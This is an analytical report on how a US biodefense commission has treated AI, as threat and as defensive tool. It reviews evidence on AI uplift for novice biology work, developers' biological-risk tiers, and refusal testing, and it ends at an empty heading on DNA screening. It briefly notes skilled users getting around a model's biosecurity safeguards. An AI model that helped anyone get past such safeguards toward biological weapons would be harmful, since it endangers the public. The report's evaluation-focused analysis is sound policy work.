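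Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on the risks of combining AI and biotechnology, also helped with the research. Even so, the report's section on future threats covers biotechnology, travel, climate and laboratory accidents but does not mention AI.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense built on some of these ideas in July 2026. Three of its six areas for investment in AI extend the original priorities: surveillance and forecasting, diagnostics and countermeasures, and attribution. Attribution has become harder since 2021, when the commission wanted tools to distinguish natural DNA from engineered DNA. It now also wants them to recognize sequences that an AI system generated or improved. Two of the other areas, the testing of AI models and digital watermarks for AI-generated sequences, have no counterpart among the original 15 priorities.

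### What the Athena Agenda added

The 2021 Apollo Program report mainly lists technologies and reasons to want them. The Athena Agenda, published in April 2022, assigns the work to particular officials and names laws for Congress to amend.

The National Security Advisor and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have 180 days to write the technology strategy. A subcommittee of officials from 15 departments and agencies would then have two years to carry it out. The list of members omits the Secretary of Energy, which is odd because the commission wants help building forecasting algorithms from the national laboratories, most of which the Department of Energy oversees.

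The commission also made its funding request more precise. It asked Congress for at least $10 billion a year for ten years, on top of existing biodefense spending, with authority to spend the money over several years. In September 2021 the Biden administration had proposed its own American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, which would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year.

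AI appears in three new places. In the discussion of threats, the commission lists AI among the fields converging with biology. In an action item on the Food and Drug Administration, it suggests AI-based models as one way to speed up the authorization of medical products. It also proposes an "AI-powered interactive website" where people could enter their circumstances and find out when to isolate or take a test.

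The website was a fairly forward-looking suggestion seven months before the release of ChatGPT. But the commission had complained that federal guidance on masks, tests and vaccines confused people, and a chatbot that draws on such guidance will probably give confusing answers. In the action item that follows, the commission does not mention the website and only tells the Secretary of Health and Human Services to identify technologies that could help with communication.

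The commission also dropped machine learning when it turned the two older ideas into recommendations. On surveillance, it recommended that five departments define what users need and offer companies incentives, but it didn't specify a method. On attribution, it repeated the case for machine learning and praised two intelligence research programs, but both recommendations that followed were about screening DNA orders. Congress could therefore have adopted the whole Athena Agenda without funding an AI attribution tool.

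### BioWatch and *Saving Sisyphus*

The government launched BioWatch, its network of air samplers, in 2003 after the anthrax letters. The Department of Homeland Security runs it in about 35 metropolitan areas. The samplers draw particles onto filters. Once a day, someone takes the filters to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of five or six known pathogens.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) describes a system that costs nearly $80 million a year and has barely improved since it began. Results can arrive up to 36 hours after a pathogen has passed a sampler, when sick people may already be in the hospital. False positives are frequent, so local officials must consult federal agencies before they can decide whether a result means anything. Testing destroys the filters, so the FBI would have no physical sample from them. The department's inspector general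 found that unplugged equipment and security breaches had disrupted work in 34 of the 35 areas.

The department's planned replacement, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), would use sensors to continuously measure biological material in the air and an algorithm to raise an alarm when the readings rose above their usual level. MIT Lincoln Laboratory was still developing the algorithm in 2021. The commission never calls the algorithm AI, but its 2026 update lists "anomaly detection" among the AI tools it wants.

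The commission expected the final algorithm to allow about one false alarm per day at each location. With just one location in each of 35 areas, that would be 12,775 false alarms a year. A real attack might not happen for decades, so responders would soon learn to ignore the alarms, even if the system never missed a pathogen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also warned that the department was depending on a single unproven algorithm and had no fallback.

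The commission mentions machine learning itself in one sentence, recommending its use alongside sequencing to distinguish natural pathogens from those made in a laboratory. This might help investigators after an attack, but it would do nothing about late results or false alarms.

For those problems, the commission prefers several independent checks. It praises the Pentagon's system, in which cheap particle counters run all the time and trigger a second device when they find something unusual. That device contains engineered cells that glow on contact with certain pathogens and can give a result within minutes. An on-site laboratory then confirms the result. The commission wanted Congress to end BD21, and it wanted the Department of Homeland Security to buy at least three existing technologies within 180 days and replace the old equipment within 18 months.

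### A worked example: forecasting an outbreak

The Athena Agenda outlines how the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's data priorities would fit together. Sequencing, non-invasive detection, both kinds of diagnostic test and digital surveillance would feed the national public health data system, which would supply data to the forecasting center. The following example uses invented numbers to show where machine learning could be used.

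The commission describes using a language model to group and flag related disease notices. Suppose several clinics in one city post notices about an unusual pneumonia. The model, which reads thousands of bulletins a day, groups these notices and flags them. An epidemiologist then calls the clinics, doctors take samples, and a laboratory sequences a new virus.

Hospitals now begin to report cases, but some reports arrive late. By the end of the week, the center has received 120 reports. A machine-learning model trained on earlier outbreaks estimates that only 60 percent of the week's cases have reached the center, so the true number is probably 120 divided by 0.6, or 200. The commission complains that forecasters sometimes wait weeks for data, but it does not propose this kind of estimate.

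The center then projects the outbreak forward. If new cases double every week, 200 this week will become 800 two weeks from now. If 5 percent of patients need a hospital bed, the city should expect 40 admissions that week. The result depends heavily on the estimate of missing reports:

| Estimated share of cases reported so far | Estimated cases this week | Cases in two weeks | Hospital admissions |
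|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 120 | 480 | 24 |
| 60 percent | 200 | 800 | 40 |
| 40 percent | 300 | 1,200 | 60 |

A health official with 45 free beds would be comfortable with the first two forecasts but would need to act on the third. The center should therefore show the whole range to the official, who has to weigh the risk of opening beds too early against the risk of opening them too late.

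To estimate late reports, the model needs an archive of what each hospital had reported on each day of past outbreaks, and the final totals. To project cases, the center needs to know how the disease spreads and what measures are in place. The commission also lists past patterns of transmission, data on people's movements, and how people change their behavior when they hear about a threat. A new virus makes both tasks harder. Hospitals may report it more slowly than influenza, and a model trained on influenza would then underestimate the outbreak.

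### What the government funded and built

The government paid for parts of what the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wanted, mostly in response to COVID-19. In 2020, before the Apollo report, Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) $500 million to modernize public health data. The American Rescue Plan, the 2021 relief law, provided $1.7 billion for sequencing. The commission publicly commended the Biden administration's preparedness plan on September 3, 2021.

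None of this created the Apollo Program. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) lists the program first among the Blueprint's science and technology recommendations. So the commission was still seeking hearings on the program more than three years after proposing it. In the 2026 update, the commission again calls for sustained investment.

The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics is the closest match to one of the 15 priorities. The agency established it in August 2021, seven months after the Apollo report, with initial money from the American Rescue Plan. Its job is to model and forecast outbreaks, help agencies share compatible data and explain the results to decision-makers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense welcomed the center but wanted more for it, including data from across the government and forecasting algorithms from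 the Department of Defense, the national laboratories and private companies.

It also asked Congress to authorize the center in law. The commission had warned that a program not authorized in law can end when a new administration loses interest. Temporary pandemic money carries a similar risk, because a forecasting center needs staff and data between emergencies as well as during them.

The center's parent agency, the CDC, lost about a quarter of its employees in 2025, according to Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025). Layoffs that October also reached important biodefense staff elsewhere in the federal health bureaucracy, though officials later reversed more than half of the dismissals. For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut the CDC's program budget from $6.7 billion to $5.5 billion, or about 18 percent, after adjusting for a planned reorganization.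 These agency-wide figures don't measure how much staff or money the forecasting center has kept.

The same budget request contains a "Biothreat Radar" that the CDC wants to develop. It would include metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry, which is close to another Apollo priority. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The commission has recommended the technique since 2021.

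BioWatch has been the clearest disappointment. The commission's first Blueprint called for the department to replace the detectors by 2020 or remove them, according to the National Academies' proceedings of a workshop on BioWatch, published in 2018. The commission was still calling for a replacement in 2024.

### Cost, feasibility and faith in technology

The commission concedes that $10 billion a year is a lot of money, but argues that COVID-19 will probably cost the United States more than $16 trillion, about 160 times the program's ten-year budget. This is a strong argument for spending more on prevention, because on those figures the program would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one equally costly pandemic by about 0.6 percentage points.

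The argument is weaker as a case for this particular budget. The 2021 report does not show how the commission arrived at $10 billion or divide the money among the 15 priorities, so a reader can't tell whether needle-free vaccines deserve more than forecasting. The 2026 update made this problem slightly worse by adding a sixteenth priority without estimating its cost or suggesting which of the others should receive less.

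Feasibility is a more serious problem, and some of the best evidence of it comes from the commission. *Saving Sisyphus* describes how one department failed for nearly two decades to improve one detection system. The Athena Agenda reports that only one of the federal centers for rapid drug and vaccine manufacturing remained by the end of 2021. The same government would have to succeed with 15 technologies at once to meet the 2030 goal.

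The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense replies that the failures were mostly managerial. In its view, better detectors already existed, but the department never decided what it needed and consulted local officials and industry too little. This is plausible, but it underestimates how much harder it is to make a technology work outside the laboratory. The National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018) notes that one well-staffed, well-funded laboratory can make nearly any advanced technology work consistently. BioWatch has to work every day in dozens of places with different air, staff and budgets. AI would face the same difficulty, since a model trained on what is normal in one subway station might raise constant alarms in another.

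A critic could also say that the commission expects too much from technology. The commission acknowledged in 2021 that technology is "only one part" of ending pandemics and that the country also needs stronger public health systems, clearer responsibilities and better cooperation between levels of government. In the Athena Agenda, it added a recommendation on public trust and blamed low trust for some of the reluctance to take COVID-19 vaccines. But the $10 billion a year would pay for the technology strategy. The other improvements depend on Congress and the White House carrying out the Blueprint, which they had largely failed to do.

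Better AI would not remove this dependence. The Commission writes in its appendix on the country's weaknesses that good and bad health data are often almost impossible to tell apart, and that health care and public health systems usually can't exchange information. A forecasting model can estimate how many reports are late, but only if hospitals eventually send them.

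## Does the commission present AI mainly as a threat or as a defensive tool?

Since 2023, the commission has written about AI more often as a threat than as a defensive tool, although its formal position since July 2026 is that AI is both. In 2021 and 2022, it wrote about AI almost entirely as something useful. Of 32 passages on AI from 2021 to July 2026, 12 describe a threat, 11 describe a defensive tool, six describe both, and three mention AI only in passing. All 12 of the threat passages date from 2023 or later, compared with four of the 11 passages on defensive tools.

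### How to sort the passages

A passage here means a paragraph or recommendation in which the commission, one of its chairs or its director names AI or machine learning. Neighboring paragraphs that make the same point count as one passage, and so does a recommendation with several parts. Text that the commission reprinted elsewhere counts only once, and the views of invited witnesses do not count.

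Each passage goes into one of four groups:

- **Threat:** AI helps someone cause biological harm or get around an existing defense.
- **Tool:** AI helps people prevent, detect, investigate or respond to an outbreak or attack.
- **Both:** The passage covers harmful and defensive uses.
- **In passing:** AI appears in a list, with no explanation of what it would do.

A passage is also either a call for action or only a description. It is a call for action if it recommends a specific step; a general appeal for urgency or cooperation does not count.

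Some passages are hard to classify. The Atlantic Council's announcement of the commission's June 2026 meeting treats AI as a threat, although the phrase "defensive activities" could suggest a tool. The Council promised a discussion of these activities, whose purpose was to "mitigate the use of AI in biological weapons development". The announcement lists topics and makes no recommendations.

In its May 2026 toxins report, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for intelligence agencies to focus on AI-designed toxins, but it leaves AI out of the matching recommendation. A strict reader could therefore treat the passage as description. It counts here as a request for action because it identifies who must act and what they must do.

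### Public statements from 2023 to 2025

The commission had several good opportunities to discuss AI in these years and often did not. On March 21, 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, it held a meeting in Washington on national preparedness, biosurveillance, and the real-time collection and analysis of data. AI is relevant to at least the last two, but the commission did not include it in the stated aims of the meeting.

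The 2024 Blueprint, which made a recommendation on AI, was the main exception. On May 8, 2025, a year after its release, the commission's director gave the commissioners a public address, *The State of U.S. Biodefense* (George, 2025). She discussed foreign weapons programs, terrorism, laboratory accidents and natural disease, but not AI. She warned that China was about to overtake the United States in biotechnology. She also complained that the country was falling back on a "human sentinel surveillance system", in which officials learn about a disease only after people get sick. The commission had suggested machine learning for this problem in 2021, but she did not mention it. Much of the address was about cuts to federal budgets and staff.

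In the same month, the commission's *Battle Rattle* (2025) made ten recommendations on military biodefense, none of which involves AI. The subject could easily have come up, since the commission wanted the Pentagon to gather better intelligence on biological weapons, coordinate its research, and build a tool for estimating how pathogens spread inside military buildings.

The commission's next meeting, on July 22, 2025, dealt mainly with the new administration. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2025), which announced the meeting, lists four aims concerning the basic requirements of biodefense, the administration's priorities, the effects of reorganizing federal departments, and strategies for future biological threats. The agenda (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025) includes a science and technology panel on research, the approval of medical products,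 and security in biotechnology. One of the speakers worked for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, so AI may well have come up, but the commission did not advertise it as a panel topic.

A speech or meeting notice that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence of the commission's views. It suggests that AI was not at the top of the commission's agenda in mid-2025, but not that the commissioners thought AI was harmless or useless.

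### George's testimony in September 2025

On September 16, 2025, George testified before a House subcommittee at a hearing on agroterrorism (attacks on crops, livestock or the food supply). In her written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (George, 2025), she said that technology had made it easier to turn biological agents into weapons, but she did not say which technology.

She was slightly more specific when Representative Kennedy, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked about the findings of the 2024 Blueprint. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing transcript, *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*, she replied that biological threats had increased steadily for 11 years and that new ones were coming. Her first example was "AI combined with bio", followed by the growing overlap between biology and chemistry and the rising use of toxins. She mentioned AI only in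 passing, without explaining what it would help an attacker do.

Her other answers suggest that AI was not her main worry about agriculture. When Kennedy asked for the most concerning agroterrorism threat, she chose an attack with a disease already present in the United States, such as anthrax or plague. Investigators would struggle to tell such an attack from a natural outbreak. When another member asked what Congress and the administration should do, she called for more diagnostic tests and more resources for law enforcement.

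Two university witnesses at the same hearing saw AI as a defensive tool. One of them, Daniel Wims of Alabama A&M University, wanted agricultural scientists to work more closely with specialists in AI and cybersecurity. In written answers after the hearing, he also proposed adding AI to a portable laser device that detects contaminants in food.

Cristopher Young of Auburn University gave the U.S. House of Representatives a more detailed proposal, also in writing. Researchers would first compare images of poultry and dairy cattle from areas with and without avian influenza. The images would be hyperspectral, meaning they record many narrow bands of light, including some that people cannot see. If the two sets differed, researchers would train neural networks to recognize the difference and test them on animals with a confirmed diagnosis. The proposal describes AI in biosurveillance more fully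 than most of the commission's own work does. But Young was speaking for himself and his university at the subcommittee's invitation, so his proposal is not evidence of the commission's position.

### Toxins and the June 2026 meeting

The commission returned to AI in its toxins report, published on May 28, 2026. All five of the report's passages on AI are about threats. In the first two, the commission wrote that AI and synthetic biology together let people create new toxins or strengthen existing ones, and that this makes treaties harder to verify. In the passage on intelligence, it warned that large language models make it easier to design toxic proteins, and that an adversary could design one that current methods would not detect.

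The last two passages concern the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. The treaty prohibits the use of any toxin as a weapon, but countries have to declare and open to inspection only the two toxins on its official lists, ricin and saxitoxin. The commission warned that AI will speed up the production of new, unlisted toxins. It recommended that the secretary of state nominate eight more toxins for listing, but recognized that a longer list cannot deal with "novel or AI-derived toxins". It therefore also recommended that the secretary have the US ambassador ask the treaty's technical staff for methods that can identify a toxin whether or not it is listed.

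This is one of the commission's better requests about AI, because it ties the risk to a weakness in a particular safeguard and proposes a remedy. But the weakness does not depend on AI. European governments concluded that Russia killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a poison from a South American frog. Epibatidine was not on the treaty's lists either, and the treaty organization's scientific advisers had left it out of their assessment of the most relevant toxins. Methods that do not rely on a list would be useful even if nobody designed a toxin with AI.

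The commission does not mention any defensive use of AI in the toxins report, even when it discusses how doctors could diagnose poisoning, how companies could develop treatments, how inspectors could find contaminated food, and how investigators could trace a toxin to its maker. Less than six weeks later, it asked for investment in AI for diagnosis, drug discovery and forensics. The toxins report also supports its claim that AI makes toxic proteins easier to design by citing a 2025 article about a use of AI that is usually protective, predicting toxicity in drug discovery to avoid harmful compounds.

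The meeting on June 4 also focused mostly on threats. None of its four panels was about AI-assisted vaccine design or disease forecasting. The panel on defenses beyond DNA screening was to discuss early-warning systems, but the Atlantic Council did not say in the agenda whether these would use AI.

An agenda shows the questions the commission wanted to ask but not the speakers' answers. The speakers' views count as the commission's only where it adopted them in its own text.

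### The position the commission adopted in July 2026

A month after a meeting mostly about the dangers of AI, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense took a more balanced position in its July 7 update to the Apollo Program. Of the update's eight passages on AI, three are about threats, one is about defensive uses, and four combine the two. The commission also called AI a means of strengthening its other 15 priorities.

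The six areas for investment show the same balance. Defenders would use AI for surveillance and medical countermeasures, while watermarking, model testing and synthesis screening mainly protect against misuse. Forensics fits both categories, because investigators would use AI partly to recognize the products of other AI systems.

The most optimistic passage has the weakest sourcing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense claims that specialized biological models can predict protein structures, model how pathogens evolve and sort surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. It cites only two OpenAI announcements for this, one of which introduces a model for life sciences research.

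When the commission's leaders announced the decision, George's statement treated AI as a defensive tool, Shalala's as both a tool and a threat, and Ridge's as a threat. In HSToday, George called this "an incredibly exciting time for society" and spoke only about using new knowledge for defense. Shalala said AI could transform vaccines, diagnostics and treatments, but warned that attackers might benefit first if the country did not invest and set clear policy. Ridge said AI was changing the calculations of hostile governments and other attackers, and that the federal government was not equipped for such rapid advances. None of the three asked for a specific step.

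### The counts

The table combines this material with the passages from the Blueprint and the technology reports. The first row covers the original Apollo Program, *Saving Sisyphus* and the Athena Agenda.

| Period | Threat | Tool | Both | In passing | Total | Ask for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2024 (the Blueprint) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
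| May–June 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| July 2026 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 13 |

The commission is about equally likely to ask for action whether a passage presents AI as a threat or as a defensive tool. Five of the 12 threat passages contain a request, as do five of the 11 tool passages. The other three requests are in passages about both. The requests differ considerably in scope. In Recommendation 10, the commission asks for a federal committee to produce a national strategy on AI risks, while one of its requests about tools is for better equipment for postal investigators.

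Another reader could reasonably count some of these mentions differently. The three passing mentions all come from lists of dangers or of technologies that create them, so counting them as threats would raise the threat total from 12 to 15. Counting the toxins report once instead of five times would lower the total to eight, but threats would still outnumber tools by eight to four from 2023 on.

The larger problem is that the passages are not independent. The 24 passages since 2023 come from six sources, and more than half are in the toxins report and the July update, which the same small staff produced within six weeks. The sample contains no opinion articles and no transcripts of the commission's meetings, where members might speak more freely. It is good enough to show that the commission now takes AI seriously as both a threat and a defensive tool, and that it pays more attention to the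 threats. Percentages or a trend line would suggest far more precision than 32 passages can give.

### What might explain the shift?

The commission emphasized AI's use as a defensive tool in 2021 and 2022, and treated it as both a tool and a threat in 2024. It said almost nothing about AI in 2025, then emphasized threats in the spring of 2026 and both threats and defensive uses that July. The commission has not explained these shifts, so any account of their causes is partly guesswork.

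The release of capable chatbots may explain why the threat from AI became a regular theme, but not why the commission's attention to it rose and fell. All the reports from 2021 and 2022 came out before ChatGPT, and the commission described language models as a danger in both the Blueprint and the toxins report. But it said little about AI in 2025, when chatbots were improving quickly.

In its July update, the commission explains its concern by citing trials in which people with modest scientific training made better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to an advanced AI model. It also cites the 2025 study in which redesigned proteins got past DNA screening. These are good reasons for a greater interest in AI in 2026, but they do not explain why the commission left defensive uses out of its toxins report in May and then emphasized them in July.

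The change of administration in January 2025 may have contributed to the commission's quiet year on AI. George told the commissioners that May that federal cuts were at the top of their minds, and the July meeting was largely about the cuts. They could plausibly have crowded out AI, although she did not say so. The administration cannot explain the difference between the toxins report and the July update, because both appeared under the same president.

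A change of co-chair is a less likely explanation for the commission's new interest in AI. The commission finished the Blueprint, which already treated AI as a threat, shortly before it chose Shalala to succeed Lieberman in April 2024. AI became a priority more than two years later. In September 2025, the commission moved to the Atlantic Council, and Anna Eshoo, who had represented part of Silicon Valley, became a commissioner. These changes came closer to that shift, but no source connects either one to the commission's views on AI.

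New staff expertise does not explain the timing either. John O'Brien, who appears to have co-written the 2020 paper on AI and biotechnology, was already on the staff when the commission published its military report, which does not mention AI.

The subject of each document explains more of the pattern than any of these events. The Apollo Program is a list of technologies to invest in, so it presents AI mostly as a useful technology. The toxins report is about a weapon, so it presents AI as a way to make that weapon more dangerous. The Blueprint covers both threats and technologies, and it describes AI as a danger in its chapter on intelligence and as a help to drug regulators in its chapter on science and technology. George's remarks follow the same pattern. She listed AI among the new threats at a hearing on terrorism, and less than a year later she talked about its opportunities when announcing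 a technology priority.

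## Does the evidence support what the commission says about AI?

The evidence supports some of what the commission says about AI. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that AI systems know a lot of practical biology and help beginners give better answers and write better plans. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than beginners who had only the internet.

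In its July 2026 update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense mentioned only trials that tested planning, and it gave no source for them. It also described a weakness in DNA screening without saying that a software update had already fixed most of it. Its claims about defense are plausible, but it offered almost no measurements to support them.

### What the written tests measure

The best-known test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Many include an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

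Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets it right only by picking every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000, so the human experts' average of about 22 percent is better than it sounds.

AI models surpassed the experts some time ago. In the original study, the best model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped develop the test, later examined an OpenAI model before its release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had.

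The commission cites the VCT in a sentence asking for "repeatable uplift trials measured against meaningful baselines". The VCT has a meaningful baseline, the experts' scores, but it tests the model by itself, so it is not an uplift trial.

### Beginners at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. The beginners worked on difficult problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only ordinary internet resources.

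AI raised beginners' average accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent after statistical adjustment. That is a little more than a threefold increase. The 4.16-fold improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is a ratio of odds. Beginners with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The table compares their VCT results with a newer model's score from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The versions of the test differed somewhat, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

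| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet only | 5 percent |
| Experts without AI | 22 percent |
| Beginners with mid-2025 AI models | 28 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58 percent |

The study has two main weaknesses. Most of the written results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, all with some background in science or engineering, did the longer programming tasks. Also, on one long virology task, the beginners with AI did no better than the others, probably because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. AI may help less when a person already has the right document.

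On most of the tests, the models alone did better than the beginners who used them. Zhang and colleagues infer that people were not getting the best available help from the models, and suggest that this may be partly because they relied on the models too little. Better training in how to use AI might therefore produce more uplift from the same models.

The trials the commission mentioned were about plans for acquiring biological weapons, which is closer to what Anthropic has tested. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic found notable uplift in such trials of two 2025 models, but that earlier uplift studies sometimes involved only eight to ten people. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives results from a later virology trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent. People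 using that model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

These results fit the commission's claims that people with modest training make better plans with AI and that newer models help more. But the commission also wrote that "that gap closed" within months, without saying which gap. It probably meant that beginners using AI were catching up with experts, because if the gap between people with and without AI had closed, AI would have stopped helping.

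### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Both groups could search the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

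The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Refusals by the models are unlikely to explain this result, because the developers' safety filters were off.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

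The range is so wide because very few participants completed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

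The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It therefore didn't test whether AI would help someone set up a laboratory or obtain supplies.

### Why a high score need not mean uplift

Both studies used models from about the same period, so better technology doesn't explain why AI helped so much more with desk work. The tasks differed, and so did what the beginners needed from the models.

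An expert writes a test question in precise language and includes the facts that matter. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter or recognize a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials or made mistakes with genetic sequences. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

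Some skills are also hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to hold an instrument. Laboratory work also requires many steps to all go right, whereas a written test gives credit for each correct answer separately. Someone with an 80 percent chance of getting each of ten steps right has only about an 11 percent chance of getting through all ten on one attempt.

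Inexperience with AI may also partly explain the result. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs. But people who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so encouraging more use would probably not have changed the result.

### What the developers say about their own models

Anthropic divides biological and chemical risk into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

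In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2. But in the detailed section, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be fully confident about CB-1, that its results suggest the model "may" cross the line, and that, as a precaution, it treats the model as having crossed it.

The supporting evidence is mixed. Biologists who used the model to try to develop dangerous scenarios gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Testers found that the model was good at reviewing research and planning logistics but rarely had new ideas, sometimes presented guesses as figures, and was too optimistic until someone challenged it. People who knew the subject tended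 to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. Beginners had much the same problem in the laboratory trial.

Skilled attackers may therefore gain more from current models than beginners do. Anthropic came close to saying this in June 2026, when it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. In an outside review of Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the company's assessment focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers, because the company already treats several models as able to help people with basic training.

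OpenAI first gave a product its "High" rating for biological risk in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Fortune (2025) said the rating meant that the model could meaningfully help beginners. But OpenAI had written that it did not have definitive evidence of this and was taking a precautionary approach. News reports and policy papers can easily omit this caveat and make a precautionary rating look like an experimental result.

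OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests of whether the model refuses harmful biological requests from people trying to get around its training. It reports high refusal rates that improve on those of earlier models. These rates are evidence about a safeguard, but a model can refuse reliably and still have dangerous knowledge, so they don't measure how much help an attacker would get if the safeguard failed.

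Google DeepMind has a comparable system of "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model without protective measures may create a heightened risk of severe harm. One category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. The three companies' labels are not interchangeable, because each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. The companies also change these thresholds and tests. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

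All of this evidence comes from companies assessing products they want to sell, although outside specialists do some of the testing. Outsiders can judge the results only if the companies describe their methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard, to see what the developers include and omit. The commission's call for secure, repeatable testing is a sensible response to this dependence on the companies.

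There is also a little evidence from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that Anthropic described the users as working scientists and did not say they meant harm. The case shows that skilled people can get around safeguards, but it is not a known attempt to make a weapon.

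### The limits of biological design tools

The studies so far are about language models. The most authoritative review of biological design tools is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025). A committee of specialists wrote it for the Academies, which advise the US government on science.

The committee found that the abilities of these tools depend heavily on the data they are trained on. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins with considerable accuracy, was trained on the experimentally determined structures of about 200,000 proteins. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on the fifth chapter of the committee's report, explains that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

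This matters because a pathogen is far more complicated than a protein. A blog post also titled *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which reproduces the committee's summary figure, says AI models have limited ability to predict pathogenesis, the process by which an organism causes disease. A tool that can't predict this well is not much use for designing a more dangerous pathogen or for warning public health officials which new variant to worry about, so the shortage of data limits defenders as well.

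The commission wrote that design tools can create new proteins, "predict how genetic changes will affect an organism", and engineer molecules that don't exist in nature. The claims about proteins and molecules are sound, but judging by the committee's evidence, the one about organisms needed a qualification. But that evidence is now more than 18 months old, and the committee recommended watching the available data for signs that new abilities were coming.

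### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

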